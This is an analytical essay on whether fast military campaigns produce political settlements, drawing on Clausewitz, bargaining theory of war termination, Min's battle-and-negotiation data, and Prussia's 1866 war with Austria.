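# Battlefield Speed and Political Control: Whether Fast Campaigns Win Wars, and What Machine-Speed Fighting Changes

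## Speed, tempo and political purpose: the ideas needed to judge a fast war

How fast an army wins and what its government gets out of the war are separate matters, and how they relate is an old problem in strategy. Governments go to war to obtain something, such as a province or an end to a threat, and their armed forces try to beat the enemy's forces so that the government can get it. Armies have often finished their part in days or weeks, while the politicians were still working out what to ask for or when to stop. Examples run from Prussia's war against Austria in 1866 to the AI-assisted air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The recent cases add the problem of *machine speed*, a pace set by software that leaves a person no time to weigh each decision.

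### Three kinds of speed

Military staffs divide war into levels. The *tactical* level is the single engagement. The *operational* level is the campaign, in which a commander arranges many engagements in time and space. The *strategic* level is the use of force for the war's purpose, which involves deciding whom to fight first, what to attack and how much to commit. Most manuals use only these three levels and treat the purpose as part of strategy. Separating the purpose into a *political* level is useful because a government can run a competent strategy while its ministers still disagree about what they want the war to achieve.

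"Fast" means different things at the tactical, operational and political levels. *Tactical speed* is how quickly forces find, decide on and strike a target, or move and fight, in one engagement. *Operational tempo* is the rate at which a force links engagements into a campaign, relative to the enemy. An army that changes its plan daily has a high tempo against an opponent who needs three days to issue new orders, but a low one against an opponent who needs an hour. *Political tempo* is the rate at which governments set aims, take in what has happened, consult, negotiate and order a stop. It depends on cabinets meeting and envoys receiving instructions, and sometimes a beaten government has to fall before anyone in the capital will ask for terms.

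Gains at one level do not automatically carry over to the level above. Faster gun crews do not speed up a campaign that is waiting for fuel, and a faster campaign does not force the enemy's cabinet to reach a decision. A *ceasefire* stops the fighting, but resolving what the war was about takes a *settlement*. Between the two, a government negotiates for its *war aims*, the political conditions it wants the war to produce, though it may not have worked them out by then.

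France in 1940 shows how far a battlefield victory can be from a political settlement. Germany attacked on 10 May. Its armoured divisions came through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French high command had thought a poor route for tanks, and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. Phillip Meilinger (2017), in *Time in War*, lists the drive among his examples of how an army's sudden arrival can cause panic. A new French government asked for terms on 17 June and signed an armistice on the 22nd, six weeks after the attack. Britain, which had got most of its expeditionary force home from Dunkirk and still had its navy, refused to negotiate. Hitler did not order preparations for a landing there until 16 July. On 22 June 1941, exactly a year after the armistice, Germany invaded the Soviet Union with Britain still in the war. Germany had won the decisive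 battle in late May 1940, but its aims towards Britain were still unsettled in July, and it never signed a peace treaty with France. The speed of the campaign took France out of the war but did not persuade Britain to negotiate. It would be wrong to blame speed for this outcome, because Hitler had wanted a war in the east for years and a slower victory over France would not have given him a fleet.

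### Clausewitz on why real wars leave time for policy

In *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz concludes that war is a continuation of policy by other means, and a good part of his argument is about time. This is the best-known sentence about war and politics, but it is usually quoted as a maxim, without the argument. The book was published in 1832, after his death, and drew on his experience as a Prussian officer in the wars against Napoleon.

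Clausewitz starts by defining war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will. Nothing in this definition limits the violence, so in pure logic both sides must go to extremes. If one side uses force without restraint, the other has to match it. Each side has to aim at disarming the other, because until it does so it may be disarmed itself. And each has to raise its effort to match the other's, which leads the other to raise its own again.

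Clausewitz says real wars would reach the extreme of violence only under three conditions. The war would have to break out suddenly, unconnected to the two states' earlier dealings. It would have to consist of a single decision, or of several at the same moment. Its result would have to be complete in itself, with nobody considering the political situation that would follow. He argues that real wars don't meet these conditions. States know a good deal about each other and judge by what they see, and a conquered state often regards its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may repair.

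His reply on the second condition, in section 8 of the opening chapter, bears most directly on fast war. A country resists with its army, its territory and population, and its allies. It can commit the whole army at once, but not every fortress, river and inhabitant, and allies often join only after the war has begun, sometimes to restore the balance that the first battle upset. Hence a complete concentration of all means in one moment "is contradictory to the nature of War". Because both sides expect a later round, both hold something back from the first. Germany's position after June 1940 fits this rather well. It had won about as large a first decision as a country can win, but most of the force that eventually beat it had not been on the field.

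Once Clausewitz sets the extreme aside, the political object again becomes the measure of how much effort the war deserves. That still leaves a puzzle, which he returns to in Book III. He observes that armies at war normally stand still, and that in the lesser wars of earlier times troops were inactive for nine-tenths of their time under arms. Yet if it suits one commander to fight in four weeks' time, it must suit his opponent to fight now, so it seems that one side should always be attacking.

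Part of his explanation is plain fear, of danger and also of responsibility. Another part is ignorance: a commander barely knows his own position from one moment to the next and has to guess at the enemy's, and people tend to guess too high. The remaining cause is the strength of the defence, for which he offers a scrap of algebra. Let *a* be an army's strength and *b* the advantage of defending. A side that gives up the defensive to attack loses *b*, and the enemy gains it, so that the gap between them is

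(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*.

The formula is figurative, as he says, but it shows that two armies can both be right to wait at the same moment, because each is too weak to attack the other.

When action in war stops, Clausewitz wrote, the standstill "dilutes that action with the element of time". It dampens the sense of danger and gives the losing side a chance to recover. The slower the war, the more easily a general can repair a mistake. If action never paused, each act would follow closely on the last and would be more consequential and more dangerous.

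The argument reaches its main point in section 23. If war were the perfect discharge of violence that the definition implies, it would displace policy as soon as it began. Like a mine once it explodes, it could go only where "preparatory arrangements" had directed it. Real war comes in pulses of varying strength, "always lasting long enough to admit of influence being exerted on it", so it can remain an instrument of policy. The famous sentence about war as a continuation of policy follows directly afterwards.

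In Book VIII, Clausewitz writes that war has its own grammar but no logic of its own, so the military point of view has to give way to the political one. Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the Prussian armies in 1866 and 1870, disagreed about how far this held once the fighting had started. Clausewitz therefore wants the commander-in-chief in the cabinet, but adds that this works only if the government sits near the theatre of war, where it can settle things without serious delay. The Austrian emperor did so in 1809, as did the allied sovereigns from 1813 to 1815. Elsewhere he complains of the time lost when an army has to exchange messages with an absent prince, since no commander's powers can cover every case. Both remarks concern political tempo, which in his time was limited by the speed of a messenger on horseback.

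Clausewitz also limits what politicians can demand of war. The political object, he writes, is "no despotic lawgiver" and must fit the means available. A government that expects an effect its army cannot produce will damage its own war, and the policy is then at fault.

### The culminating point

Book VII of Clausewitz's *On War* describes an attacker as giving up military strength immediately for advantages that will count later in the peace negotiations. The attacker loses more strength with each step forward, because troops are needed to besiege or watch fortresses the enemy still holds and to guard the supply road, while replacements have further to come. Advancing can also weaken the attacker politically, since allies may drop out and other powers may take fright and come to the victim's aid.

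Clausewitz thought that a few attacks bring peace before the attacker's strength runs out, but that most lead only to a point at which the remaining force can just hold what it has and wait for peace. This is the *culminating point*. Past it "the scale turns", and the defender's reaction is commonly much more violent than the original blow. Napoleon's campaigns had shown him that an army's superiority could sometimes last until the enemy fell, but he expected most future wars to be of the older kind. It is hard for an attacking government to time an offer of terms, because its bargaining position is best at about the moment when further success looks most likely and an offer looks least necessary.

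Clausewitz uses an analogy from physics to explain why a competent general would advance past the culminating point. A force that would stop a moving body if it acted gradually will fail if it has no time to act. In the same way, a general needs time and quiet to absorb the reasons for stopping. Meanwhile the campaign goes on, so the attacker passes the point "without being aware of it". An exhausted army may even find it easier to advance than to halt, like a horse pulling a load uphill.

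*On War* comes closest in this passage to the idea that the tempo of a war can leave too little time for judgement. The passage is mostly about commanders rather than cabinets, but a commander must guess, among other things, whether the enemy will collapse or turn furious, and whether other powers will be dismayed or roused. Those are political questions, and an army's own reports from the front are a poor source of answers.

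### Where the inference begins

Clausewitz says that the slower a war moves, the easier it is for a general to repair his errors. Later readers have inferred that the nearer a war comes to one instantaneous blow, the less a government can correct it after it has begun. This extends his claim from generals to governments and supposes that faster weapons could push real wars toward that extreme. Clausewitz himself describes the extreme, the exploding mine, in order to say that no real war is there. I think the inference is reasonable, but it runs into some difficulties in his own text.

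Clausewitz expected the most violent wars to need the least political correction. When the motives are powerful, he says, the military and political aims are close together, and the war only *looks* less political. If he is right, speed is most dangerous when a government wants something small and its armed forces can do something very large very quickly.

The mine creates a second difficulty, because somebody decided in advance where to lay it. Similarly, a very short war may still be under political control if the government fixed its aims, limits and terms beforehand. How much a government loses by having no time to make decisions during the war depends on how well it used the time before the war, and on whether the enemy behaves as the plan assumed. Germany in 1940 had an excellent plan for reaching the Channel but no comparable plan for what to do if Britain refused to negotiate.

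Duration alone is also a bad measure. Six weeks is plenty of time for a small cabinet that has already drafted its terms, but very little for a coalition whose members want different things. A better measure compares the operational tempo with the political tempo of the particular governments, on both sides, that have to reach a decision.

### What speed buys

Clausewitz favored haste. In Book VIII he argues that delay usually helps the loser. Envy, jealousy and fear for themselves bring outsiders to the loser's side and pull the winning coalition apart. Waiting for reinforcements also gives the enemy time to collect its own. "No conquest can be finished too soon", he concludes, and he compares those who advocate advancing in cautious stages to a man who wants to cross a wide ditch by first jumping halfway.

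But he adds a condition: the attacker must be confident that victory will not rouse new enemies who force him to let the first one go. When Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, he brought Russia down on himself but was strong enough to cope. In Spain he could have managed against Britain alone, but the war with Austria in 1809 forced him to weaken his army there. Speed leaves third parties less time to intervene, but the size of the victory gives them more reason to. A quick win therefore settles matters only if outsiders are too slow to prevent the result and then willing to accept it.

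The modern case for speed rests more on its effect on the people under attack. Meilinger, a retired US Air Force colonel, argues that moving quickly brings surprise, which does more psychological than physical harm. He compares the Roman destruction of Carthage with the bombing of Hiroshima. The devastation was similar, he says, but Hiroshima stunned the world because one aircraft did it in an instant. Speed also saves attackers' lives, because fewer aircraft spend less time in danger. In the first 24 hours of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, coalition aircraft hit 152 separate targets, more than the US Eighth Air Force had hit in its first year over Europe. Precision weapons explain much of that difference, and it is hard to say how much speed itself contributed.

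Meilinger himself warns against plans that depend on exact timing, though he does not mean this as an objection to speed. On 1 August 1943, 177 American bombers left Libya to attack the Romanian oil refineries at Ploesti, all due to arrive together. Thunderstorms broke up the formation, and radio silence kept the crews from re-forming it. Two groups arrived early and alerted the defences, and two more turned at the wrong landmark. The force lost 54 aircraft and 532 airmen, and only three of the bombers were fit to fly the next day. Meilinger writes that the planners had made everything depend on one thing and had no answer when it failed.

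Nearly all of this evidence is tactical or operational, except for Vietnam. A US National Security Council paper of December 1964, which Meilinger quotes, proposed air strikes on North Vietnam that would increase step by step. Washington would watch for signs that Hanoi was yielding and remain free at any time "to proceed or not, to escalate or not". It is hard to imagine a plan that took more care over political tempo, yet it failed. This is a problem for anyone who reads Clausewitz on pauses as advice to fight slowly, because the planners built in pauses and Hanoi took advantage of them.

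### Hughes and the "cult of the quick"

Meilinger concludes that the bombing of North Vietnam was never hard or swift enough. The historian Thomas Hughes had already attacked that reading in *The Cult of the Quick* (2001), an essay in *Aerospace Power Journal*. He notes that American commanders wanted a massive, rapid campaign, but political leaders refused it for fear of bringing in China or the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether such a campaign would have broken Hanoi or roused the new enemies Clausewitz warned about. North Vietnam fought patiently and won, which makes the war an odd basis for arguing that the next campaign should be faster.

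Hughes was criticising the Pentagon's faith in speed. The Air Force's basic doctrine manual referred to speed as an advantage at least 22 times in 85 pages. After NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, Generals Wesley Clark and Michael Short, who had quarrelled about almost everything during the campaign, both told the US Senate that it should have gone faster. Hughes thought this view confused speed with time. Time always matters in war, but a commander can exploit it by slowing down as well as by hurrying, and an enemy who is content to wait can take advantage of an opponent's haste.

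Hughes is most useful on how the confusion arose. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, concluded from dogfights in the Korean War that combat is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"), and that the pilot who completes it sooner tends to win. Boyd then extended the idea to everything up to national strategy. The armed services resisted for years, partly because a rule for cockpits did not obviously hold for campaigns. In the 1990s, however, precision weapons and instant communications persuaded many officers that the levels of war were merging, and joint doctrine said that one event might cut across all three. This made it easy to assume that what was true of dogfights was also true of wars. Hughes adds in a note that Boyd's own theory was subtler, since it concerned relative speed and allowed for changes of pace.

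Hughes's historical evidence is weaker, and he admits that his sketches are "thumbnail assessments". He notes that Germany and Japan planned for short wars and lost long ones. He also says that the side that struck first and fast in Korea lost, though that war ended roughly where it began. But weak states often choose speed because they expect to lose a long war, as Hughes himself says of the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Their defeats may therefore reflect their weakness more than the value of speed. His best case for a slower pace is NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. Aircraft dropped bombs on only 12 of 22 days, with at least one pause of five days, and a negotiated peace followed within months. But Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives were pressing the Serbs at the same time.

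Hughes makes the stronger argument about the levels of war, and Meilinger's examples don't contradict it, since they mostly show speed winning engagements and campaigns. Neither explains why a government that has just watched an army collapse would accept or refuse terms, a question that bargaining theory addresses. In June 1940 the French cabinet in Bordeaux and the British cabinet in London had seen the same six weeks of fighting, but France signed an armistice while Britain kept fighting.

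## How wars are settled, and why agreement can lag behind the fighting

In June 1940 the French and British cabinets had the same news, but France could expect to lose the rest of the country if it fought on, while Britain had the Channel, its navy and some hope of American help. Studies of *war termination*, the process by which governments stop the fighting and agree on terms, start from a government's comparison of what it can get by signing now with what it expects from fighting on.

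### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting and would have done better to agree at the start to whatever terms they end up with. In its example, two people have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, they can fight for the whole sum at even odds, which costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better than a fight.

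The same reasoning works for a prize of size 1, such as a disputed province. Side A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting brings losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, as fractions of the province's value. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting and accepts any larger share. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it will let A have any share below *p* + *b*. The shares between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* make up the *bargaining range*. If *p* is 0.7, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.15, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.85.

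The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about *p*. Suppose B thinks A's chance is only 0.4. B will then concede at most 0.55, but A still wants at least 0.6, so they fight. Given the true odds, a deal at 0.7 would have left both better off.

Fearon argues that states may still disagree about their chances of winning after comparing notes, because each has a reason to bluff and knows that the other does. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Together, the two estimates added up to well over 100%. Japan had better information from its spies but couldn't use it to get concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

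Fearon explicitly treats each state as a single rational actor. That is reasonable for explaining why wars start, but it leaves out the pace of political decisions. The two states in his model, A and B, accept a good offer immediately because they have no cabinets to convene and no envoys waiting for instructions.

### How battles change minds

If disagreement about strength keeps a war going, fighting should help end it by showing who was right. Slantchev (2003) modeled this idea in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. Two sides fight over a row of objectives, such as forts, one battle at a time. Each battle moves the front one step, and a side that loses every objective loses the war. Between battles, the sides take turns making settlement offers. One side doesn't know how strong the other is, and it revises its estimate after each battle and each offer.

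A worked example, with numbers invented for the purpose, shows the effect of one battle. B's estimate of 0.4 might be an average of two possibilities that it thinks equally likely: A is strong and would win the war with probability 0.7, or A is weak and would win with probability 0.1. A strong A wins any single battle 60% of the time and a weak one 30%. Then A wins the first battle. By Bayes' rule, B should now put the chance that A is strong at

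0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = ⅔,

which raises its estimate of *p* to 0.5 and the most it will concede to 0.65. A still wants 0.6, so one lost battle has opened a narrow range between 0.60 and 0.65. (The ground A gained would shift the odds further, but the example leaves that out.)

But with these numbers, a strong army loses its first battle 40% of the time. If it does, B's estimate falls to about 0.32, B will concede no more than 0.47, and the two sides are further from a deal than before the battle. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, proved more generally that a few noisy signals of strength can make war more likely than no signals would, even though learning favours peace in the very long run.

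Slantchev therefore gives considerable weight to negotiations. Neither side can fake the result of a battle, but that result is only a crude measure of strength. Offers and refusals carry more precise information, though the side making them may be bluffing. A government that rejects decent terms and accepts another month of losses sends a signal that a weaker government could not easily imitate. The war can stop once the two sides roughly agree on how likely the various outcomes are, even if neither believes it is beaten.

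He predicts that if the less informed side wins its first battles against an opponent that is in fact strong, it becomes too optimistic and lowers its demands too slowly, so the war lasts longer. Early defeats lead it to lower its demands sooner. A fast campaign that opens with victories can therefore delay a settlement.

In a correction to the 2003 article, Slantchev (2006) found a mistake in the proof of its main equilibrium, in which the war lasts just long enough for weak, middling and strong opponents to reveal themselves. In the reworked version, a patient opponent of middling strength may imitate a strong one by making an offer it knows the other side will refuse. Offers are therefore a less reliable guide to an opponent's strength than the 2003 article implied. The basic step, in which a side updates its beliefs after a battle, doesn't depend on the faulty proof.

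### What speed adds

An advantage of a high operational tempo is that more battles take place each week, so the losing side gets more evidence sooner. A government that would have needed a year to learn that it was weaker may learn it in two weeks, with fewer people killed.

Ten quick victories may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. The calculation above applies Bayes' rule as if each battle were a separate test. If all ten victories followed from one surprise, they show that the surprise worked but are much weaker evidence of what will happen once the defender has mobilised. A cabinet that refuses terms in the second week may therefore have judged the evidence correctly, though it may also be stubborn.

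Faster fighting doesn't ensure that anyone reads the result correctly, that the person who does has the authority to accept terms, or that the enemy believes a promise. In France in 1940, the government had to change before anyone asked for an armistice. One reason governments avoid talks is the fear that looking weak might encourage the enemy and cost them support at home, according to UCLA's account of research by Eric Min, a political scientist there.

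A hypothetical extension of the numerical example shows how fighting can outrun diplomacy. After the lost battle, B's cabinet argues for several days, agrees to concede 0.65 and sends an envoy. While he is travelling, A's army breaks through and *p* jumps to 0.9. A now wants at least 0.8, and B, if it understood its position, would give up the whole province rather than fight on. Deals are therefore still possible anywhere from 0.8 to 1, a range only slightly narrower than when both sides put *p* at 0.7. But the envoy arrives with an offer of only 0.65, which A will no longer accept.

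The late offer can also mislead A. In Slantchev's model, an unreasonable offer is a sign of strength, so A may take 0.65 for defiance when it only reflects where the forces stood last week. B could avoid the delay by authorising its envoy in advance to concede everything, but A will demand everything if it finds out about those instructions.

Agreement can lag behind the fighting even without an especially fast army. *Words of War* (Min 2025) begins with the end of the same war between Russia and Japan. The Japanese won the battle of Mukden, in Manchuria, on 9 March 1905, after sixteen days of fighting. Japan's cabinet settled its minimum terms in April, when its officials also quietly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate. The tsar waited for a fleet that was on its way from the Baltic, but the Japanese navy destroyed most of it in late May. Delegates reached Portsmouth, New Hampshire,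 on 6 August. By then Japan had seized the island of Sakhalin, the kind of late grab for advantage that Slantchev's model predicts, and it kept the southern half in the treaty of 5 September. The war had already lasted more than a year when Mukden decided the fighting on land, and the settlement took another six months.

### Promises that neither side can keep

Two governments can agree exactly about their odds of winning and still fail to make peace. In a *commitment problem*, both would accept a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no court can make it comply.

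Fearon's first example is the advantage of attacking first. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does, and war would bring losses worth 0.10 of the disputed stakes to A and 0.15 to B. A will not keep to any deal that gives it less than 0.75 of the stakes, because it could expect 0.75 from attacking (0.85 − 0.10). B will not keep to any deal that gives A more than 0.70, because B could expect 0.30 from attacking (0.45 − 0.15). No division holds, though many would leave both sides better off than war. In general, this happens when the gap between A's two chances of winning (here 0.30) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war (here 0.25).

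Faster weapons do not always make war more likely. Fearon's result requires that attacking first raises the chance of winning. If new weapons instead make total victory and total defeat both more likely, a government that cares most about survival has more reason to settle. He also thinks first-strike fears usually narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept rather than eliminate it, which leaves less room for error when something else goes wrong.

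Shifting power creates another version of the problem. The declining side may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Similarly, after a quick victory, the winner may keep fighting even if it likes the ceasefire terms, because its advantage is probably near its peak and its enemy will use the pause to mobilise. The loser worries that giving up a fortified border today will make it harder to refuse the next demand.

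Unclear war aims delay agreement further. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a war in which the defender doesn't know how much of the country the attacker wants. The two sides bargain while they fight, but the fighting doesn't fully reveal what kind of opponent each faces. The defender learns a lot about the attacker's strength from a string of defeats but little about where the attacker means to stop, and can't learn that at all until the attacker has decided.

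### Evidence from two centuries of war

Min has the best data on whether battles lead governments to settle. His article *Talking While Fighting* (2020) introduced a day-by-day record of negotiations in wars between states, and his book *Words of War* added battles. The book covers 92 wars, from the French invasion of Spain in 1823 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, with 1,708 battles and 189 rounds of talks. The warring states were negotiating on 17% of the days they were at war, and only about a quarter of the rounds ended the war.

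He scores each battle +1 if the state that began the war won it and −1 if its opponent did. He adds up the scores for the previous 60 days and ignores the sign to measure how lopsided recent fighting has been. In wars before 1945, each extra point on this measure raised the rate at which talks began by 15%, and the rate at which talks under way produced a settlement by 27%. *Words of War* reports that after 1945, lopsided fighting no longer had a clear effect on whether talks began. It more than doubled the rate at which they succeeded, though that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18% increase to a fourfold increase. The balance of battles over the whole war mattered much less than the balance over the last 60 days.

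This gives some support to advocates of speed, since a fast campaign produces lopsided results quickly. But the measure can't show whether an army won because it was fast or because it was stronger. It gives five victories in a week the same score as five victories over two months, and an army that wins five battles in a row was probably the stronger one anyway. It also weights every battle equally, so the German capture of Kiev in 1941 counts simply as a German victory, although it delayed the advance on Moscow until the weather turned. Nearly half of the battles in the data come from the two world wars.

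Min's other main finding is that governments talked on 28% of war-days after 1945, up from 11% before, largely because other states and the United Nations pushed them to. Outsiders prompted two-thirds of the post-1945 rounds of talks. Across the whole period, talks prompted by outsiders ended wars 15% of the time, compared with 34% for talks that the belligerents sought themselves. Outside peace efforts also tend to come early. Of 151 between 1945 and 1999, 75 fell in the first third of the war. None of those 75 stopped the fighting, and 61 produced no concessions. A quick diplomatic response can evidently arrive before either side has learned enough to want a deal.

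Failed talks also affect the fighting. About 30% fewer battles were under way on days with negotiations. When Min compared the 60 days before each failed round with the 60 days after it, he found that the fighting had shifted in favour of the state that had been attacked, most strongly after the first round. To check that this wasn't just the passage of time, he repeated the comparison with imaginary talks on random dates, and the shift disappeared. In *Words of War* he attributes the shift to the lull during talks, which gives a surprised defender time to mobilise. The defender therefore has a reason to offer talks early, which a fast attacker has sound reason to distrust.

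Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, measured fighting by deaths instead of battles, using data on when each country in each interstate war lost soldiers. He found that settlement became more likely as the total amount of fighting grew, and that governments were more willing to concede when their own results had worsened. A short burst of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely. This is compatible with Min's result about the last 60 days, because Min measured who was winning rather than how much fighting there had been. Together, the results suggest that a few days of intense violence is a poor way to get a government to settle unless it also changes the direction of the war.

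### Why the ending gets less planning

Fred Iklé, who later ran policy at the Pentagon under Ronald Reagan, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan their campaigns in detail but hardly plan how to end the war. Japan in 1941 is one of his examples. The navy rehearsed the attack on Pearl Harbor for weeks. The plan for ending the war, which Japan's leaders approved in mid-November, relied on Germany defeating Britain and the Americans losing the will to continue, neither of which Japan controlled.

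Part of the reason is organisational. A general staff works out how many ships and how much fuel an operation needs, and it can check its sums in an exercise. The question of how the enemy's cabinet will behave after a defeat is much vaguer, and usually no department is responsible for answering it. Iklé also stressed that officials who propose concessions during a war risk being called traitors. Better intelligence from the front doesn't remove that risk, so a government may go on fighting long after its own estimates have become unfavourable.

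Iklé's argument matters for fast campaigns because improvising an ending takes time. A government that starts thinking about terms only after its army has broken through has to do its slowest work when events are moving fastest. Governments need to draft terms sooner for a short war than for a long one, but expecting a short war is their usual excuse for not drafting them.

### When speed makes negotiation unnecessary

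A winner often doesn't need the loser's signature, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. In a *fait accompli*, a state seizes something quickly and leaves its opponent to accept the loss or start a larger fight. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Dan Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made another state hand over territory. The comparison misses threats made in private, and the totals are not success rates. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast serious doubt on the view that states gain territory mostly by bargaining over it.

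Fearon's model allows for this. A simply takes a share, and B decides whether to fight. If A knows everything about B, it takes just under 0.85 in the running example and B puts up with it. Usually A has to guess. Suppose there is one chance in five that B minds the cost of war less than A hopes, so that *b* is 0.05 and B will fight over anything above 0.75. Taking 0.75 is safe. Taking 0.85 brings an average of

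0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80,

since A expects 0.6 if it comes to war. The larger grab pays better on average, so a sensible A accepts a one-in-five risk of war.

Speed helps an attacker seize territory before the defender can reinforce it. The defender then has to attack to get the territory back, which is usually harder than holding it. This strategy works only if the defender is unable or unwilling to make that attack. India had decided to annex Goa before it invaded in December 1961, and it took the territory from Portugal in about two days, winning the fighting by 19 December. Portugal was thousands of miles away and had no force that could have retaken Goa, so it could only protest. It recognised Indian rule thirteen years later, at the end of 1974, after its dictatorship had fallen, but India hardly needed the settlement.

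Argentina seized the Falkland Islands even faster, on 2 April 1982, to gain sovereignty over them. Britain was also far away, but its navy could make the voyage, and its first ships left within days. While they sailed, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between London and Buenos Aires but got no agreement. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, and the two countries have never settled who owns the islands. The landing was about equally fast in both cases, but Argentina's leaders did not expect Britain to fight and misjudged its ability to come back.

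In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that states have adapted to this risk. They now more often seize small areas with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war. So the method works best when the territory is small enough for the victim to do without. It doesn't transfer easily to a war meant to change a government or end a weapons programme, because those aims require someone on the other side to keep complying afterwards.

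Even a successful land grab can leave a commitment problem. Russia took Crimea in about three weeks in early 2014, and Ukraine withdrew its troops without a battle for the peninsula, but no treaty followed. Ukraine could not know whether Russia would want more territory, and no Russian promise could have settled the question. Fighting began in eastern Ukraine that April, and in February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

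## Prussia in 1866 and 1870–71: the same fast army, two different endings

Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 under the same king, Wilhelm I, with Otto von Bismarck running its foreign policy and Helmuth von Moltke its general staff. Both times the Prussian army won the decisive battle within about six weeks. Austria agreed to terms 23 days after losing at Königgrätz, but France fought on for almost five months after losing at Sedan, although its army was in far worse shape than Austria's had been. The two wars come close to a controlled comparison, except that Prussia faced a different enemy and had different aims.

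### Königgrätz and the road to Vienna

In 1866 Prussia and Austria fought over the leadership of Germany, then a loose confederation of states that Austria presided over. Bismarck helped make a fast campaign possible before any troops moved. As Pfitzner writes in *War Without Policy* (2022), he secured France's neutrality and an alliance with Italy, which forced Austria to fight on two fronts. Moltke sent his troops to the frontier along five railway lines, while the Austrians depended on one to reach their assembly area in Moravia, so Prussia finished mobilising sooner despite starting later. The five lines left the army spread along a very long front, and Moltke planned to unite it on the battlefield.

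He managed it on 3 July. About 220,000 Prussians met a slightly smaller force of Austrians and Saxons near the Bohemian town of Königgrätz. Part of the Prussian force attacked in the morning and made little headway until the crown prince's army struck the Austrian flank after midday. Austria and Saxony lost more than 30,000 men and Prussia about 9,000. But most of the beaten army escaped across the Elbe, and Vienna was still more than a hundred miles away.

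According to Pfitzner, Moltke thought Prussia had to destroy the Austrian army and advance on Vienna before it could have peace. Bismarck thought Prussia already had what it had gone to war for. In a letter to his wife, he complained of "the thankless task of pouring water into the bubbling wine" and of reminding everyone that three other powers in Europe hated and envied Prussia.

France worried Bismarck most, because Napoleon III offered to mediate within two days of the battle. For a while this made Bismarck more impatient than the generals. In his memoirs, *Bismarck the Man and the Statesman*, he recalls proposing that the army cross the Danube at Pressburg (now Bratislava) instead of attacking the fortified lines at Floridsdorf, outside Vienna. An assault would have meant waiting for heavy guns, which would have given the French more time to interfere. The staff reluctantly agreed to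 his plan. Bismarck wanted the army to move fast until Austria was willing to negotiate, and then to stop.

A truce began at noon on 22 July and stopped a battle just outside Pressburg. Prussia had not consulted its Italian ally. The next day Wilhelm held a council of war to decide whether to accept the terms on offer or keep fighting. It met in Bismarck's room because he was ill. Bismarck's *Memoirs* (1906), an extract published in English, says that he alone argued for peace, and that after the king sided with the generals he walked into his bedroom and burst into tears.

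Bismarck came back the following day with his reasons on paper and an offer to resign if the war continued. In the antechamber he met two colonels who had come to report that cholera had left barely half their men fit for service. Disease had brought the army to Clausewitz's culminating point, and Bismarck expected Hungary in August to be worse. He also had in mind 1792, when dysentery had driven a Prussian army out of Champagne.

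Bismarck's political argument was that a badly injured Austria would ally itself with France and every other enemy of Prussia, and that if Austria broke up, nothing stable would take its place. He also argued that Austrian provinces would not make Prussia stronger. Wilhelm did not object to any of this but still called the terms inadequate, without saying exactly what he wanted instead. Bismarck noticed only that the king's claims "had grown considerably since July 4", the day after the battle. Wilhelm also thought that Austria, as the chief culprit, should not escape punishment. Bismarck answered that they were there to pursue a policy, not to sit in judgment.

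Bismarck wrote the memoirs in old age, after Wilhelm's grandson had dismissed him, and the scene flatters him more than anyone else in it. It is also hard to reconcile with Pfitzner's explanation that Bismarck prevailed because the king disliked fighting a fellow German state. A king with that scruple would probably not have been demanding Austrian land three weeks after his victory. In Bismarck's version, the crown prince mediated and Wilhelm grudgingly gave way. Even if Bismarck embellished the story, it is clear enough that one man, the king, could overrule the generals, that he was at headquarters, and that he decided in a couple of days, which few governments since have been able to do.

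### Why Austria could sign

The two sides signed a preliminary peace at Nikolsburg, in Moravia, on 26 July and the final treaty in Prague on 23 August. Austria accepted the end of the German Confederation and its own exclusion from German affairs. It paid a modest indemnity and gave up Venetia, which went to Italy. Prussia got Austria's share of Schleswig-Holstein, the two duchies that Prussia and Austria had taken from Denmark in 1864, but no land from Austria proper. The Austrian envoy, Count Károlyi, had refused to cede any and had insisted that Saxony, Austria's ally, stay intact, and Bismarck conceded both points.

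Emperor Franz Joseph therefore kept his throne, his capital and nearly all his territory outside Italy. If he fought on, he risked losing Vienna and facing a Hungarian rising, which Bismarck was ready to encourage. By signing, he mainly lost influence in Germany. The terms also eased the commitment problem, since they left Austria with an army and a defensible frontier if Prussia made further demands. Franz Joseph, who had begun the war, still ruled Austria, so there was no doubt that Károlyi spoke for the country.

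The smaller states on Austria's side did much worse. Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. Wilhelm had wanted to take some territory from each of his opponents, but Bismarck objected to leaving "mutilated territories" whose people would want their land back and might seek foreign help to get it. He preferred to annex a state entirely or not at all. He could be generous to Austria partly because Prussia took its gains from states whose consent it didn't need.

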